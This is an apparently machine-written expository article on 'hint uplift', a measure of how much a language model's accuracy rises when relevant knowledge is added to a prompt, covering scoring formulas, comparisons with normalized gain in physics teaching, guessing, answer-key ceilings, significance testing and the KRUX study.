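# Hint uplift: measuring task difficulty and model capability by how much a language model gains from supplied knowledge

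## What hint uplift is and what it is meant to show

Hint uplift is the improvement in a language model's score on a set of questions when a tester adds relevant knowledge to the prompt. Some researchers measure it to learn whether the questions require rare facts or long reasoning from ordinary ones. Others want to learn what the model lacks and how well it uses the knowledge it is given. The test is easy to run, since it only requires asking each question twice, with and without the added knowledge. The results are harder to interpret because quite different causes can produce the same rise in score.

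In an invented example, a tester asks a language model what happens when someone drops an ice cube made of heavy water, whose hydrogen is all in the heavier form called deuterium, into a glass of ordinary water. The model answers that the cube floats, as ordinary ice does. The tester then starts a new session and puts one sentence above the same question: a deuterium atom has about twice the mass of an ordinary hydrogen atom and takes up almost the same space. This time the model correctly answers that the cube sinks. The added sentence doesn't mention ice or sinking. To get from it to the answer, the model has to work out that a heavy-water molecule weighs about 20 units, against 18 for ordinary water, so heavy-water ice is about 11 percent denser than ordinary ice. That is enough to make the cube sink, because ordinary ice is only 8 percent less dense than water.

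The added sentence is the *hint*, and the model's performance without it is the *baseline*. *Accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right, and the *error rate* is the share it gets wrong. If the hint raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the *uplift* is 20 percentage points. The *relative error reduction* is the fall in the error rate divided by the baseline error rate. Here it is 50%, because the error rate falls from 40% to 20%.

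A single question is weak evidence. The ice cube question has only two plausible answers, and a model might drop its first answer merely because a remark about heavy atoms suggests that the obvious one is wrong. Answers also vary from run to run. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 human-written puzzles, with and without the hints that some of the posters had supplied. For the 215 puzzles that had no hints, the two prompts were identical. Accuracy on those changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles flipped in each direction between right and wrong. On the forty puzzles with hints, removing the hints lowered the two models' accuracy by 10.5 and 15.0 points. Those drops look much larger than the noise, but on forty puzzles they amount to a net change of only about four and six answers.

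Hint uplift has no settled name. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) plots it as "post-hint accuracy gain", and other work calls it the gain, the uplift or the information gain. "Information gain" is a little misleading, because in information theory it means a reduction in uncertainty, which may not match a rise in accuracy.

### Kinds of hint

Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues (2025), who study hints for human readers, describe them as guiding people toward an answer without directly revealing it. That leaves a lot of room. For the ice cube, a tester could supply any of these:

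- **A fact or definition**, such as the sentence about deuterium. It is true in general and would help with other questions too.
- **Background text**, such as an encyclopaedia entry on heavy water, with the useful sentence somewhere inside it.
- **A step of a solution**: "heavy-water ice is about 11 percent denser than ordinary ice."
- **A full solution without its last line**, ending with the calculation that the cube has 0.92 × 1.11 = 1.02 times the density of water.

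*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints of the first kind. A strong model extracts "knowledge ingredients" from another model's written reasoning. These are standalone statements of a fact, definition or mechanism that hold beyond the question at hand. For background text, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) includes instructions for a model to write a Wikipedia-style article that must not contain the correct answer anywhere. In *SciPredict*, a benchmark of scientific predictions, domain experts curate the background.

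The differences matter because a solution step already contains some of the reasoning. After the last kind of hint, the model only has to notice that 1.02 is more than 1, so a correct answer shows almost nothing about whether it lacked knowledge. Hints closer to the end of the solution are also more likely to give the answer away, which is called answer leakage. Testers can't easily tell from a hint's vocabulary whether it will work. *More Yap Less Meaning* compared helpful model-written hints with unhelpful ones and found almost no difference in their topics.

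### Two readings of the same number

The first reading treats uplift as a measure of the task. The model and the question stay the same and only the available knowledge changes, so if the error disappears, missing knowledge probably caused it. Li and colleagues explicitly adopt this reading. They take gains over the baseline as a sign of a knowledge bottleneck and persistent errors as a sign of limits in reasoning. On this reading, the ice cube question was hard because it required a fact about isotopes. A geometry puzzle that needs only familiar theorems should show little uplift from a hint that states them.

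The second reading treats uplift as a measure of the model, and here it pulls in two directions. A large uplift may mean that the model knew little. It may also mean that the model was able enough to make something of what it received. Both conditions have to hold before a hint can turn a wrong answer into a right one:

| | Able to use the knowledge | Unable to use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present** | Right both times: no uplift | Wrong both times: no uplift |
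| **Knowledge absent** | Wrong, then right with the hint: uplift | Wrong both times: no uplift |

Three of the four cells produce no uplift, each for a different reason. A model that answers correctly without the hint is in the top left cell. If it is wrong both with and without the hint, it could be in either cell on the right, and the test can't show whether it has the fact.

Averaging over a set of questions loses more information. Suppose one model could answer 80 of 100 questions if it had the relevant facts, but lacks the facts for a quarter of those 80. It scores 60% at baseline and 80% with hints. A second model could answer only 25 of the 100 even with the facts, and lacks them for four fifths of those 25. It goes from 5% to 25%. Both have an uplift of 20 points, although they differ greatly in how many questions they can answer with the facts and in how often they lack those facts.

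Let *u* be the share of questions that the model can answer once it has the knowledge, and *m* the share of those for which it lacks the knowledge beforehand. Hinted accuracy is *u*, baseline accuracy is *u*(1 − *m*), and uplift is *um*. Readers can calculate *m* by dividing uplift by hinted accuracy, so publishing both accuracies is much better than publishing only their difference. These formulas assume that the model makes no lucky guesses and that the hint supplies all the missing knowledge. They also give no information about the 75 questions that the second model misses both with and without the hint.

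Some real models fall into the awkward cells. Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, wrote a hundred two-choice questions about which objects share a material with a third object. When they gave small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) the relevant facts about materials, accuracy barely rose above guessing. Someone who saw only those results and treated uplift as a measure of the task would wrongly conclude that the questions don't depend on knowledge of materials.

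Better models do not necessarily gain less from supplied knowledge. Li and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version they had trained further on worked reasoning in mathematics and science. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, they gave each model knowledge ingredients drawn either from its own reasoning or from that of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Switching to DeepSeek-R1's ingredients raised the original model's accuracy by 13.0 points, from 34.2% to 47.2%, and the further-trained version's by 13.7 points, from 40.8% to 54.5%, so the better reasoner gained at least as much. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, across models of different sizes, giving more of a hint raises accuracy much as using a larger model does, and that the two trade off at a steady rate. Some of what a hint supplies may therefore substitute for general capability,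 which does not fit neatly into either row of the table.

### Missing knowledge and unrecalled knowledge

Another weakness of the table is that it treats knowledge as either present or absent. A model can store a fact but fail to produce it when a question calls for it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at that club.

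They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the fact, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them unless they wrote out reasoning first. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since success on either storage task counted as storage, while recall required success on all four questions. Still, models could often pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list when they couldn't produce it unaided, which is hard to explain if they had never stored the fact.

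This is a serious complication for hint uplift, because a hint that states the fact fixes both kinds of failure and raises the score equally either way. But the remedies differ. Calderon and colleagues suggest more training data or larger models for facts that a model never stored, and changes to later training or more reasoning at answer time for facts that it stored but can't recall.

A very small cue can correct many of a model's errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token (a word or fragment of a word) of the right answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions with answers longer than one token. A random token made accuracy worse, so the gain didn't come merely from starting the reply. The title refers to the experience of having a name on the tip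 of one's tongue, when the first sound can bring back the rest. But a first token also narrows the possible answers, and Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected error doesn't by itself show that the model held the fact. Better evidence is that the models also solved most of these questions without the cue, in at least some attempts, when they reasoned before answering.

The same doubt applies to people. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) describes a study of human participants in which one hint worked very well. The question was which metal is most abundant in the Earth's crust, and the hint was to think of metals in everyday items like foil and cans. Some participants presumably remembered a fact from school, but others could have written "aluminium" because of the foil, without knowing what the crust contains.

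Quizzing the model on the hint itself can help show whether the hint added new knowledge or reminded the model of something it already knew. Li and colleagues did this with a Qwen model and a version of it trained further on mathematics alone. On quiz questions about the facts that the mathematics version had used for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the two models scored about the same, 82.5% and 81.5%. When the original model received those facts as hints, its exam accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 59.0% when it received facts from its own reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the original model knew most of these facts but had failed to recall the right ones. It got about a sixth of the quiz wrong, so some of the gain could still come from new knowledge.

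### Where the idea came from

Psychologists were measuring children by how much help they needed long before language models existed. In *graduated prompting*, a tester gives a learner who gets a problem wrong a series of prewritten hints, each more explicit than the last, and counts how many the learner needs to solve it. Campione and Brown (1985) presented early data in *Dynamic assessment* on the wider approach, which includes a learner's response to help in the measurement. Feng and Heffernan report in *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* that Campione and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between scores from such tests and later learning gains, compared with 0.45 for a conventional ability score.

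Ferrara (1987), in *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development*, came close to the two-by-two problem. She gave kindergarten children hints as needed on addition problems, and then on new problems that differed from the ones they had learned. IQ and background knowledge together explained up to 37% of the variation in how much the children improved. The number of hints they needed on the new problems explained another 32%, which Ferrara attributed to the ability to apply knowledge flexibly. Children learn during such a test, which is partly its purpose, but a language model normally starts each prompt in the same state, so its baseline attempt doesn't affect the hinted one.

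The other precursor is the question-answering dataset that comes with the necessary facts. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of nearly 6,000 four-choice questions written around 1,326 elementary science facts. In one question, the solver must choose which of four objects would let the most heat through. The matching fact is that metal conducts heat, but the solver also has to recognize that a steel spoon is metal. Small neural networks trained on the dataset reached about 50% accuracy without the facts. Adding the matching fact raised accuracy by about 5 points. Adding a second fact from the question's author, which supplied the missing link, brought it to about 76%, compared with 92% for people.

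That second jump may be partly due to overlap in wording between the supplied facts and the correct answers. In one published example, the correct option says that the moon's surface has large cavities caused by explosions, and the second fact defines craters in almost exactly those words. The dataset is now mainly of historical interest, because by 2024 the medium-sized models that Yu and colleagues tested averaged about 87% on a sample of it with no facts supplied.

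## How the score is calculated and compared across datasets and models

Relative error reduction, the share of a model's baseline errors that disappears with the hint, has a simple formula. Write *A* for accuracy and *E* = 1 − *A* for the error rate, with a subscript 0 for the run without the hint and 1 for the run with it. Then

*U* = (*E*₀ − *E*₁) / *E*₀ = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

*U* is 100% if the hint removes every error, zero if the error rate stays the same, and negative if the model does worse with the hint. The two invented models each gained 20 points but have different *U* scores, because the hint removed half of the stronger model's errors and only about a fifth (20 out of 95) of the errors made by the model that started at 5% accuracy.

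### Fixed and broken answers

A hint can turn wrong answers into right ones, but it can also do the reverse, for instance by drawing the model's attention to the wrong part of a question. Call a question *fixed* if the model gets it wrong without the hint and right with it, and *broken* if the opposite happens. The number of errors with the hint is then the number at baseline, minus the fixed questions, plus the broken ones. So

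*U* = (fixed − broken) / (wrong at baseline)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. One hint fixes 20 of those answers and breaks none of the correct ones, while another fixes 32 but breaks 12. Both have a relative error reduction of 50%, although the second hint broke a fifth of the answers the model originally had right. Readers can't see this difference from the accuracies with and without each hint, so testers should also publish the number of answers fixed and broken. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which compares methods for answering multiple-choice questions, reports these counts for each method.

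Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, report the same information as rates. They asked nine models to label online comments as toxic or not, first with only the name of the task and then with definitions, worked examples or both. Their *rescue rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that the longer prompt corrects, and their *corruption rate* is the share of initially right answers that it spoils. In these terms,

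*U* = rescue rate − corruption rate × *A*₀ / (1 − *A*₀)

The multiplier on the corruption rate is 1 at a baseline of 50% and 9 at a baseline of 90%, so at 90% a corruption rate of 5% cancels a rescue rate of 45%. Strong models already answer most questions correctly, so their hints must very rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Casanova and colleagues found that the added instructions and examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors. This is a rescue rate, so the relative error reduction is even lower if the longer prompts also made some correct answers wrong. A rescue rate also needs to be compared with what random changes would produce. When there are only two labels, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so a prompt that caused a model to switch a random 20% of its labels would have a rescue rate of 20% without adding any useful information. Its corruption rate would also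 be 20%, which would show that the model was switching right and wrong answers equally often.

### Three scales for the same gain

Percentage points are the simplest scale for uplift. Some papers instead divide the gain by the baseline accuracy, which is easy to confuse with relative error reduction because people call both of them "relative". Here are all three scales on invented numbers:

| Dataset | Accuracy without and with the hint | Gain in points | Gain ÷ baseline accuracy | Relative error reduction |
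|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% → 15% | 10 | 200% | 11% |
| Medium | 40% → 55% | 15 | 38% | 25% |
| Easy | 85% → 94% | 9 | 11% | 60% |

Which dataset benefits most from the hint depends on how the gain is measured. It is the medium dataset in accuracy points, the hard one relative to baseline accuracy, and the easy one by share of errors removed. A claim that hints help most on hard questions is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

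Dividing the gain by baseline accuracy makes gains on hard tasks look largest, because their baselines are low. It also makes the maximum possible gain differ between datasets. Perfect accuracy would be a gain of 18% on the easy dataset and 1,900% on the hard one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, used this scale for a method that has nothing to do with hints. They asked a model the same question up to 40 times and took the most common answer. To see how the benefit varied with difficulty, they compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The last column below recalculates their results as relative error reduction:

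| Model | Dataset | Accuracy with one answer and with 40 | Gain ÷ baseline accuracy | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | GSM8K | 35% → 59% | 69% | 37% |
| Llama2-13B | MATH | 3% → 9% | 200% | 6% |
| Llama2-70B | GSM8K | 54% → 74% | 37% | 43% |
| Llama2-70B | MATH | 5% → 11% | 120% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 73% → 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MATH | 29% → 39% | 34% | 14% |

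Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the relative gain grows with task difficulty and noted that the smallest model gained most. Relative error reduction reverses both patterns. Llama2-13B gained 200% on MATH, but from its 35% baseline on GSM8K it could have gained at most 186%, even by answering every question correctly. As further evidence, they made arithmetic problems harder step by step and found that the gain, this time measured as a difference in accuracy, first rose and then fell.

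None of this proves that relative error reduction is the fair scale, because it has the opposite tendency. Physics teachers have argued about that tendency for two decades.

### The same formula in physics teaching

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared 62 introductory mechanics courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of basic concepts before and after instruction. He divided each course's average gain by the largest gain it could have made, and called the result the *average normalized gain*. This is *U* with teaching in place of the hint. Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, credits Frank Gery with the same formula in 1972, under the name "gap-closing measure".

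Hake used the normalised gain because it had almost no correlation with the starting score (+0.02), which suggested that he could compare very different classes fairly. The raw gain had a correlation of −0.49 with the starting score, so classes that began well seemed to learn less. The normalised gain averaged 0.23 in lecture courses and 0.48 in courses with a lot of discussion and hands-on work.

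Later studies found that normalised gain tended to be higher where starting scores were higher. Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, found this pattern across 38 classes, all taught interactively. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, found a correlation of 0.43 between starting score and normalised gain across courses in several sciences. Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the spread of students' scores, had no reliable correlation with the starting score. The choice of measure also affected the comparison between men and women. Men started with higher scores in 41 of 43 courses. They then benefited more than women in 33 of the 43 courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's *d*. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start with higher scores.

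Others disagree. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016) found no correlation between starting score and normalised gain after allowing for the test and the teaching method. Coletta and Steinert replied to Nissen and colleagues in 2020 that the apparent bias came from leaving out students' ability. Coletta and Phillips had already found that a test of scientific reasoning predicted normalised gain better than the starting score did. On this view, students who reason well both start higher and learn more from the same course, and normalised gain correctly reflects the extra learning.

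A strong model may show a large relative error reduction because it makes better use of the hint, or because the scale favours models with high baselines. A correlation between baseline and uplift can't show which explanation is right, because "the same amount of help" has no single definition for models with different baselines.

### What counts as equal help

One possible meaning is that the hint corrects the same share of each model's errors. If it corrects half of them and causes no new ones, *U* is 50% at every baseline, so relative error reduction is the right scale.

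Another meaning uses the odds of success, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. Test designers often model a person's log-odds on a question as ability minus difficulty. In such a model, a hint that makes a question easier by a fixed amount multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, *k*. Researchers use the same kind of model when they fit S-shaped curves to accuracy under graded hints.

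If the baseline accuracy is *p*, the odds go from *p*/(1 − *p*) to *kp*/(1 − *p*). Converting back to a probability gives a hinted accuracy of *kp*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*). Subtracting *p* leaves a gain of (*k* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*), and dividing by the baseline error rate, 1 − *p*, gives

*U* = (*k* − 1)*p* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*)

This rises with *p*. For a hint that triples the odds:

| Baseline accuracy | Hinted accuracy | Gain in points | Gain ÷ baseline accuracy | Relative error reduction |
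|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 150% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 7% | 64% |

So a hint that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both models gives the strong model nearly four times the relative error reduction of the weak one. If help is measured by the change in odds, *U* is biased towards strong models, as Nissen and colleagues said of normalised gain. But if help is measured by the share of errors removed, the odds are the misleading scale, because a hint that repairs half of all errors multiplies the odds by 11 at a baseline of 10% and by only 2.1 at a baseline of 90%.

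Comparisons between real models can depend on which of the two scales is used. When Li, Liu and colleagues switched their two Qwen models to DeepSeek-R1's knowledge ingredients on GPQA, the further-trained model had the larger relative error reduction (23% against 20%), but the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.7 for both.

The formula holds for a single question or a set of equally hard ones, but most datasets mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on half of a dataset's questions and a 90% chance on the rest, so its baseline is 50%. A hint that triples the odds on every question raises accuracy to 60.7%, a relative error reduction of 21%. If the model instead has a 50% chance on every question, the same hint raises accuracy to 75%, a relative error reduction of 50%. Two datasets with identical baselines and equally useful hints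 can therefore differ greatly in uplift, because one has more questions on which the model's chance is close to 50%.

### Guessing

On multiple-choice tests a model gets some questions right by luck. The usual correction takes the chance level *c*, which is 1 divided by the number of options, and rescales accuracy so that guessing scores zero:

corrected accuracy = (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes correcting leaderboard scores for this chance level. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gets the same result by adding one point for each right answer and subtracting 1/(number of options − 1) for each wrong one.

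The correction does not change relative error reduction. The corrected error rate is 1 minus the corrected accuracy, which equals *E*/(1 − *c*), so both error rates are divided by the same number and it cancels. If accuracy on four-option questions rises from 40% to 55%, corrected accuracy rises from 20% to 40%. The correction changes the gain in points from 15 to 20 and the gain relative to baseline accuracy from 38% to 100%, but *U* remains 25%.

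Suppose the model knows the answers to some questions and guesses at random among the options on the rest. Then *U* is the share of unknown questions that the hint turns into known ones, and the tester can calculate it without knowing which right answers were lucky guesses. The effect of guessing cancels out only if the chance level is the same in both runs and for all the questions in the calculation. If some questions have four options and others have ten, the tester should calculate *U* separately for each kind or accept a small distortion.

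Models and students don't always guess evenly, though. Hake warned that students with mistaken ideas about force might score below the 20% chance level on his five-option test, because the wrong options described those ideas. A model might score 10% on four-option questions for the same reason. If a hint only made it doubt its misconception and left it guessing evenly, its accuracy would rise to 25%. That would be a relative error reduction of 17%, even though the model still wouldn't know any of the answers.

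Guessing also inflates the counts of fixed and broken questions, even when it doesn't change *U*. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions twice without a hint, guessing afresh each time. It will get about 25 right in each run, but about 19 questions will go from wrong to right and about 19 from right to wrong. The rescue rate is therefore 25%, even though the net change is zero.

### Imperfect ceilings

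Wrong answer keys cause a problem that doesn't cancel. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores only about 90%. Some of its "errors" are then errors in the dataset, and no true hint can remove them. With a ceiling *C*, the share of removable errors that the hint removes is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (*C* − *A*₀)

Suppose a hint raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 86%. The ordinary relative error reduction is 6/20, or 30%. If bad answer keys limit attainable accuracy to 90%, the reduction is 6/10, or 60%. A weaker model that goes from 20% to 44% also scores 30% on the ordinary formula, but the lower ceiling raises its score only to 34%. Ignoring bad keys therefore understates uplift most for the strongest models, because impossible questions make up the largest share of their remaining errors. This bias works against *U*'s tendency to favour strong models,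 but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to be the same size.

Correcting with a wrong ceiling also distorts the score. If the true ceiling in this example is 95%, the right figure is 40%, but a tester who assumes 90% will publish 60%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) warns that underestimating the ceiling likewise inflates scores for probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Garg scores a probe by its position between a floor, which simpler information already achieves, and a ceiling. The hint formula above is the same calculation with the baseline as the floor. Where possible, it's better to remove faulty questions from both runs than to correct with an estimated ceiling.

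Ambiguous questions are harder to classify. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the causes of unreliable answers into missing context, which a longer prompt can supply, and subjective differences, which it can't resolve. A question that omits the temperature needed to answer it is missing context. A hint that states the temperature raises the ceiling by making the question answerable, so the improvement should not be counted as evidence that the model lacked knowledge.

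### Ways to compare datasets and models

Testers have several ways to put uplift on a common scale, and they answer different questions.

One way to compare uplift across datasets is to standardise it within each dataset. The tester runs the same group of models on every dataset, subtracts the group's average uplift on that dataset from each model's uplift, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group averages 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a model at 30% scores +2. On another dataset, where the group averages 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model at 40% scores −0.5. This removes differences in hint quality and in the number of wrong answer keys, provided that they affect all the models alike. It also makes every dataset average zero, so the scores can't be used to tell which dataset needs more knowledge. The scores also depend on the group, so adding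 two very weak models changes every model's score.

A similar method divides a model's uplift by that of a reference model. If the reference model's relative error reduction is 40% and another model's is 30%, the second scores 0.75. This works well if better hints help both models in proportion. The score is misleading if the reference model can already recall most of the facts for one dataset, because its small uplift there makes every other model appear to depend heavily on supplied knowledge. The division also adds the reference model's random error to every other model's score.

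The results from several datasets can be combined into one figure by averaging the ratios or by pooling the errors. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong on one dataset and 40 wrong with hints, its errors fall by 20%. If it gets 5 of 100 wrong on a second dataset and 1 wrong with hints, they fall by 80%. The average of the two ratios is 50%. Pooling gives 55 errors before hints and 41 after, a reduction of about 25%. Pooling is equivalent to averaging the ratios weighted by each dataset's baseline errors. A simple average weights the datasets equally, so the four answers corrected on the easier dataset raise the score more than the ten corrected on the harder one.

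Physics teachers face the same choice with students in a class. Hake pooled the scores, but many later researchers calculated a gain for each student and averaged those. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics instructors, notes that most studies don't state which method they used. Bao calculated both figures for a class of 105 students at Ohio State University. The pooled gain was 0.435 and the average of individual gains was 0.364, partly because quite a few students with medium or high starting scores improved little or got worse. An average below the pooled gain means that students who started with few errors eliminated a smaller share of them than students who started with many.

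Random error can also distort individual ratios. A student who makes lucky guesses on the first test seems to have started high and gained little. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024) showed that measurement error alone can make individual gain appear related to starting score, even when everyone learns at the same rate.

A single figure also doesn't show where the gains occurred. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) ranks students by starting score and plots how much of the class's total gain comes from each part of the ranking. A similar analysis of hint uplift would rank questions by how often the model gets them right at baseline, over several runs, and show the uplift for each band. The tester would need to measure that uplift against fresh baseline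 runs, because scores on questions the model failed in the first runs will partly recover by chance.

The most flexible method is logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of a right answer as a sum of separate terms:

log-odds = ability of the model − difficulty of the question + effect of the hint

The hint term is the natural logarithm of *k* in the constant-odds example. The method gives each question its own difficulty, so it can handle datasets that mix easy and hard questions. The tester can add a term for each combination of model and hint to check whether some models benefit more than others after accounting for their starting performance. Casanova and colleagues fitted a regression of this type to results from six of their models, with terms for the text, the model, the kind of prompt and the subject area.

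With one model and one answer per run, the estimate of *k* that allows each question its own difficulty is the number of fixed questions divided by the number of broken ones. The invented hint that fixed 32 and broke 12 has a *k* of 2.7. The hint that fixed 20 and broke none has an infinite *k*, although both had a relative error reduction of 50%. An infinite estimate is no use by itself, but it does show that the hint broke no questions, which *U* does not show.

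Logistic regression still assumes that two hints help equally if they multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. In its ordinary form it also ignores guessing, so it would treat a 25% score on four-option questions as real ability, though testers can add a minimum score to account for this. For most purposes it seems sensible to publish accuracy with and without hints first, along with the counts of questions that hints fixed and broke, and then check whether a conclusion holds on both the error scale and the odds scale. If a model ranks first on only one scale, its ranking depends on an assumption about hints that the data may not support.

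### How uncertain the score is

Hint tests have a statistical advantage because the model answers the same questions in both runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point difference is better evidence that the second student is more able.

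The *paired bootstrap* uses this advantage to calculate a confidence interval for *U*. From a test of 500 questions, a computer draws 500 at random, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two answers together. It calculates *U* for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A, B, C, or Stable?* used 10,000 such draws. To compare the uplift of two models, the tester keeps all four answers to a question together and calculates the difference between the two values of *U* for each draw.

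McNemar's test checks only whether the hint had a net effect. If it had none, changed answers should be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose a hint fixes 8 questions and breaks none. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the hint instead fixes 12 and breaks 4, the net gain is still 8 and *U* is the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

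The choice of significance test rarely matters much. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests, including the paired bootstrap and two forms of McNemar's test, to seven pairs of models with nearly equal scores. The tests agreed on six pairs. On the seventh, the two forms of McNemar's test gave p-values of 4.9% and 5.4%, on either side of the conventional 5% threshold.

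Repeating the runs and averaging the results often reduces the uncertainty more. Some of the uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and some from the model answering the same question differently from run to run. Averaging reduces only the second kind, but that can be a large part of the total. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* puts the noise in a paired comparison at about 4% with single answers and 1 to 2% with averaging.

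Extra runs, however, add less information than extra questions, because ten answers to one question, or answers under five wordings of one hint, tend to be right or wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions along with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If several questions share a background passage, the tester should resample the passages.

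Relative error reduction is imprecise when baseline accuracy is high, because each question changes it by 1 divided by the number of baseline errors, however large the dataset is. A model that gets 98% on 250 questions makes five errors. If a hint fixes three of them and breaks nothing, *U* is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for three out of five runs from about 15% to 95%. For 60 repairs out of 100 errors, the interval runs from 50% to 70%. Bootstrapping is also a problem here, because some resamples will contain no baseline errors, which leaves *U* undefined.

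High baselines also allow very large negative scores. *U* can't exceed 100%, but its lower limit is −*A*₀/(1 − *A*₀), which is −4,900% at a baseline of 98%. A hint that lowers accuracy from 98% to 94% has a relative error reduction of −200%, and one such result can dominate the average of a dozen datasets. Nissen and colleagues note that individual students' normalised gains can likewise go as low as about −32, or −3,200%.

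Marx and Cummings proposed *normalized change* as a remedy. It treats gains as before but divides losses by the largest possible loss, so the score always lies between −100% and 100%. The fall from 98% to 94% then counts as −4%. But small losses nearly vanish while small gains stay large, which biases the average upward. If a useless hint moves accuracy from 98% to 99% on one run and to 97% on another, the normalized changes are +50% and −1%, which average about +24%. Ordinary *U* gives +50% and −50%, which correctly average zero. Pooling the errors across datasets before dividing avoids the huge negative values without this bias, because a dataset with five baseline errors then has little weight.

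## Comparisons with and without supplied knowledge

Li and colleagues ran an unusually thorough comparison, called KRUX (Knowledge & Reasoning Utilization eXams), of models with and without their knowledge ingredients as hints. The ingredients raised two small models' scores on hard science questions by 12 and 15 points. The controls rule out some simple alternative explanations for the gains, but they don't show how much of the reasoning the hints supplied.

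### How KRUX works

1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. The source is either the model under test or a stronger one, usually DeepSeek-R1.
2. An extractor, normally DeepSeek-R1 again, turns that reasoning into a list of knowledge ingredients.
3. Li and colleagues check the lists by hand. They reviewed ingredients from 300 sampled pieces of reasoning, looking for references to the question or its options, for parts of the final answer, and for facts that weren't in the source. They report that every list passed.
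4. The tested model receives the ingredients above the original question. Li and colleagues repeat this with the ingredients in five random orders and average the scores.

One of their published examples concerns a treatment for a genetic disease, in which a synthetic molecule called a Morpholino makes the cell skip a faulty section of a gene's RNA copy. The question is which of four things the treatment does not involve: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. Some of the ingredients from DeepSeek-R1 are background, such as the fact that Morpholinos are antisense molecules that bind to matching RNA. Others state that R-loops aren't directly involved in this kind of RNA processing and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to skipping sections.

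All of these sentences are general statements about biology, so they fit the definition of an ingredient. But together they link two of the four options to the process and separate the other two from it, so someone who knew no biology could use them to narrow the choice to two. In the list extracted from Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on the same question, one of the five sentences even answers the question directly, by stating that using a Morpholino to skip a section does not involve R-loops. If lists like these count as free of leaks, the standard was lenient.

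### What KRUX found

The tested models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ("Qwen") and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ("Llama"). On GPQA, here a set of 448 four-choice questions, DeepSeek-R1's ingredients raised Qwen's accuracy from 35.27% to 47.19% and Llama's from 28.13% to 43.57%. On LabBench, a set of laboratory biology questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.38% to 41.40% and Llama's from 33.55% to 42.27%.

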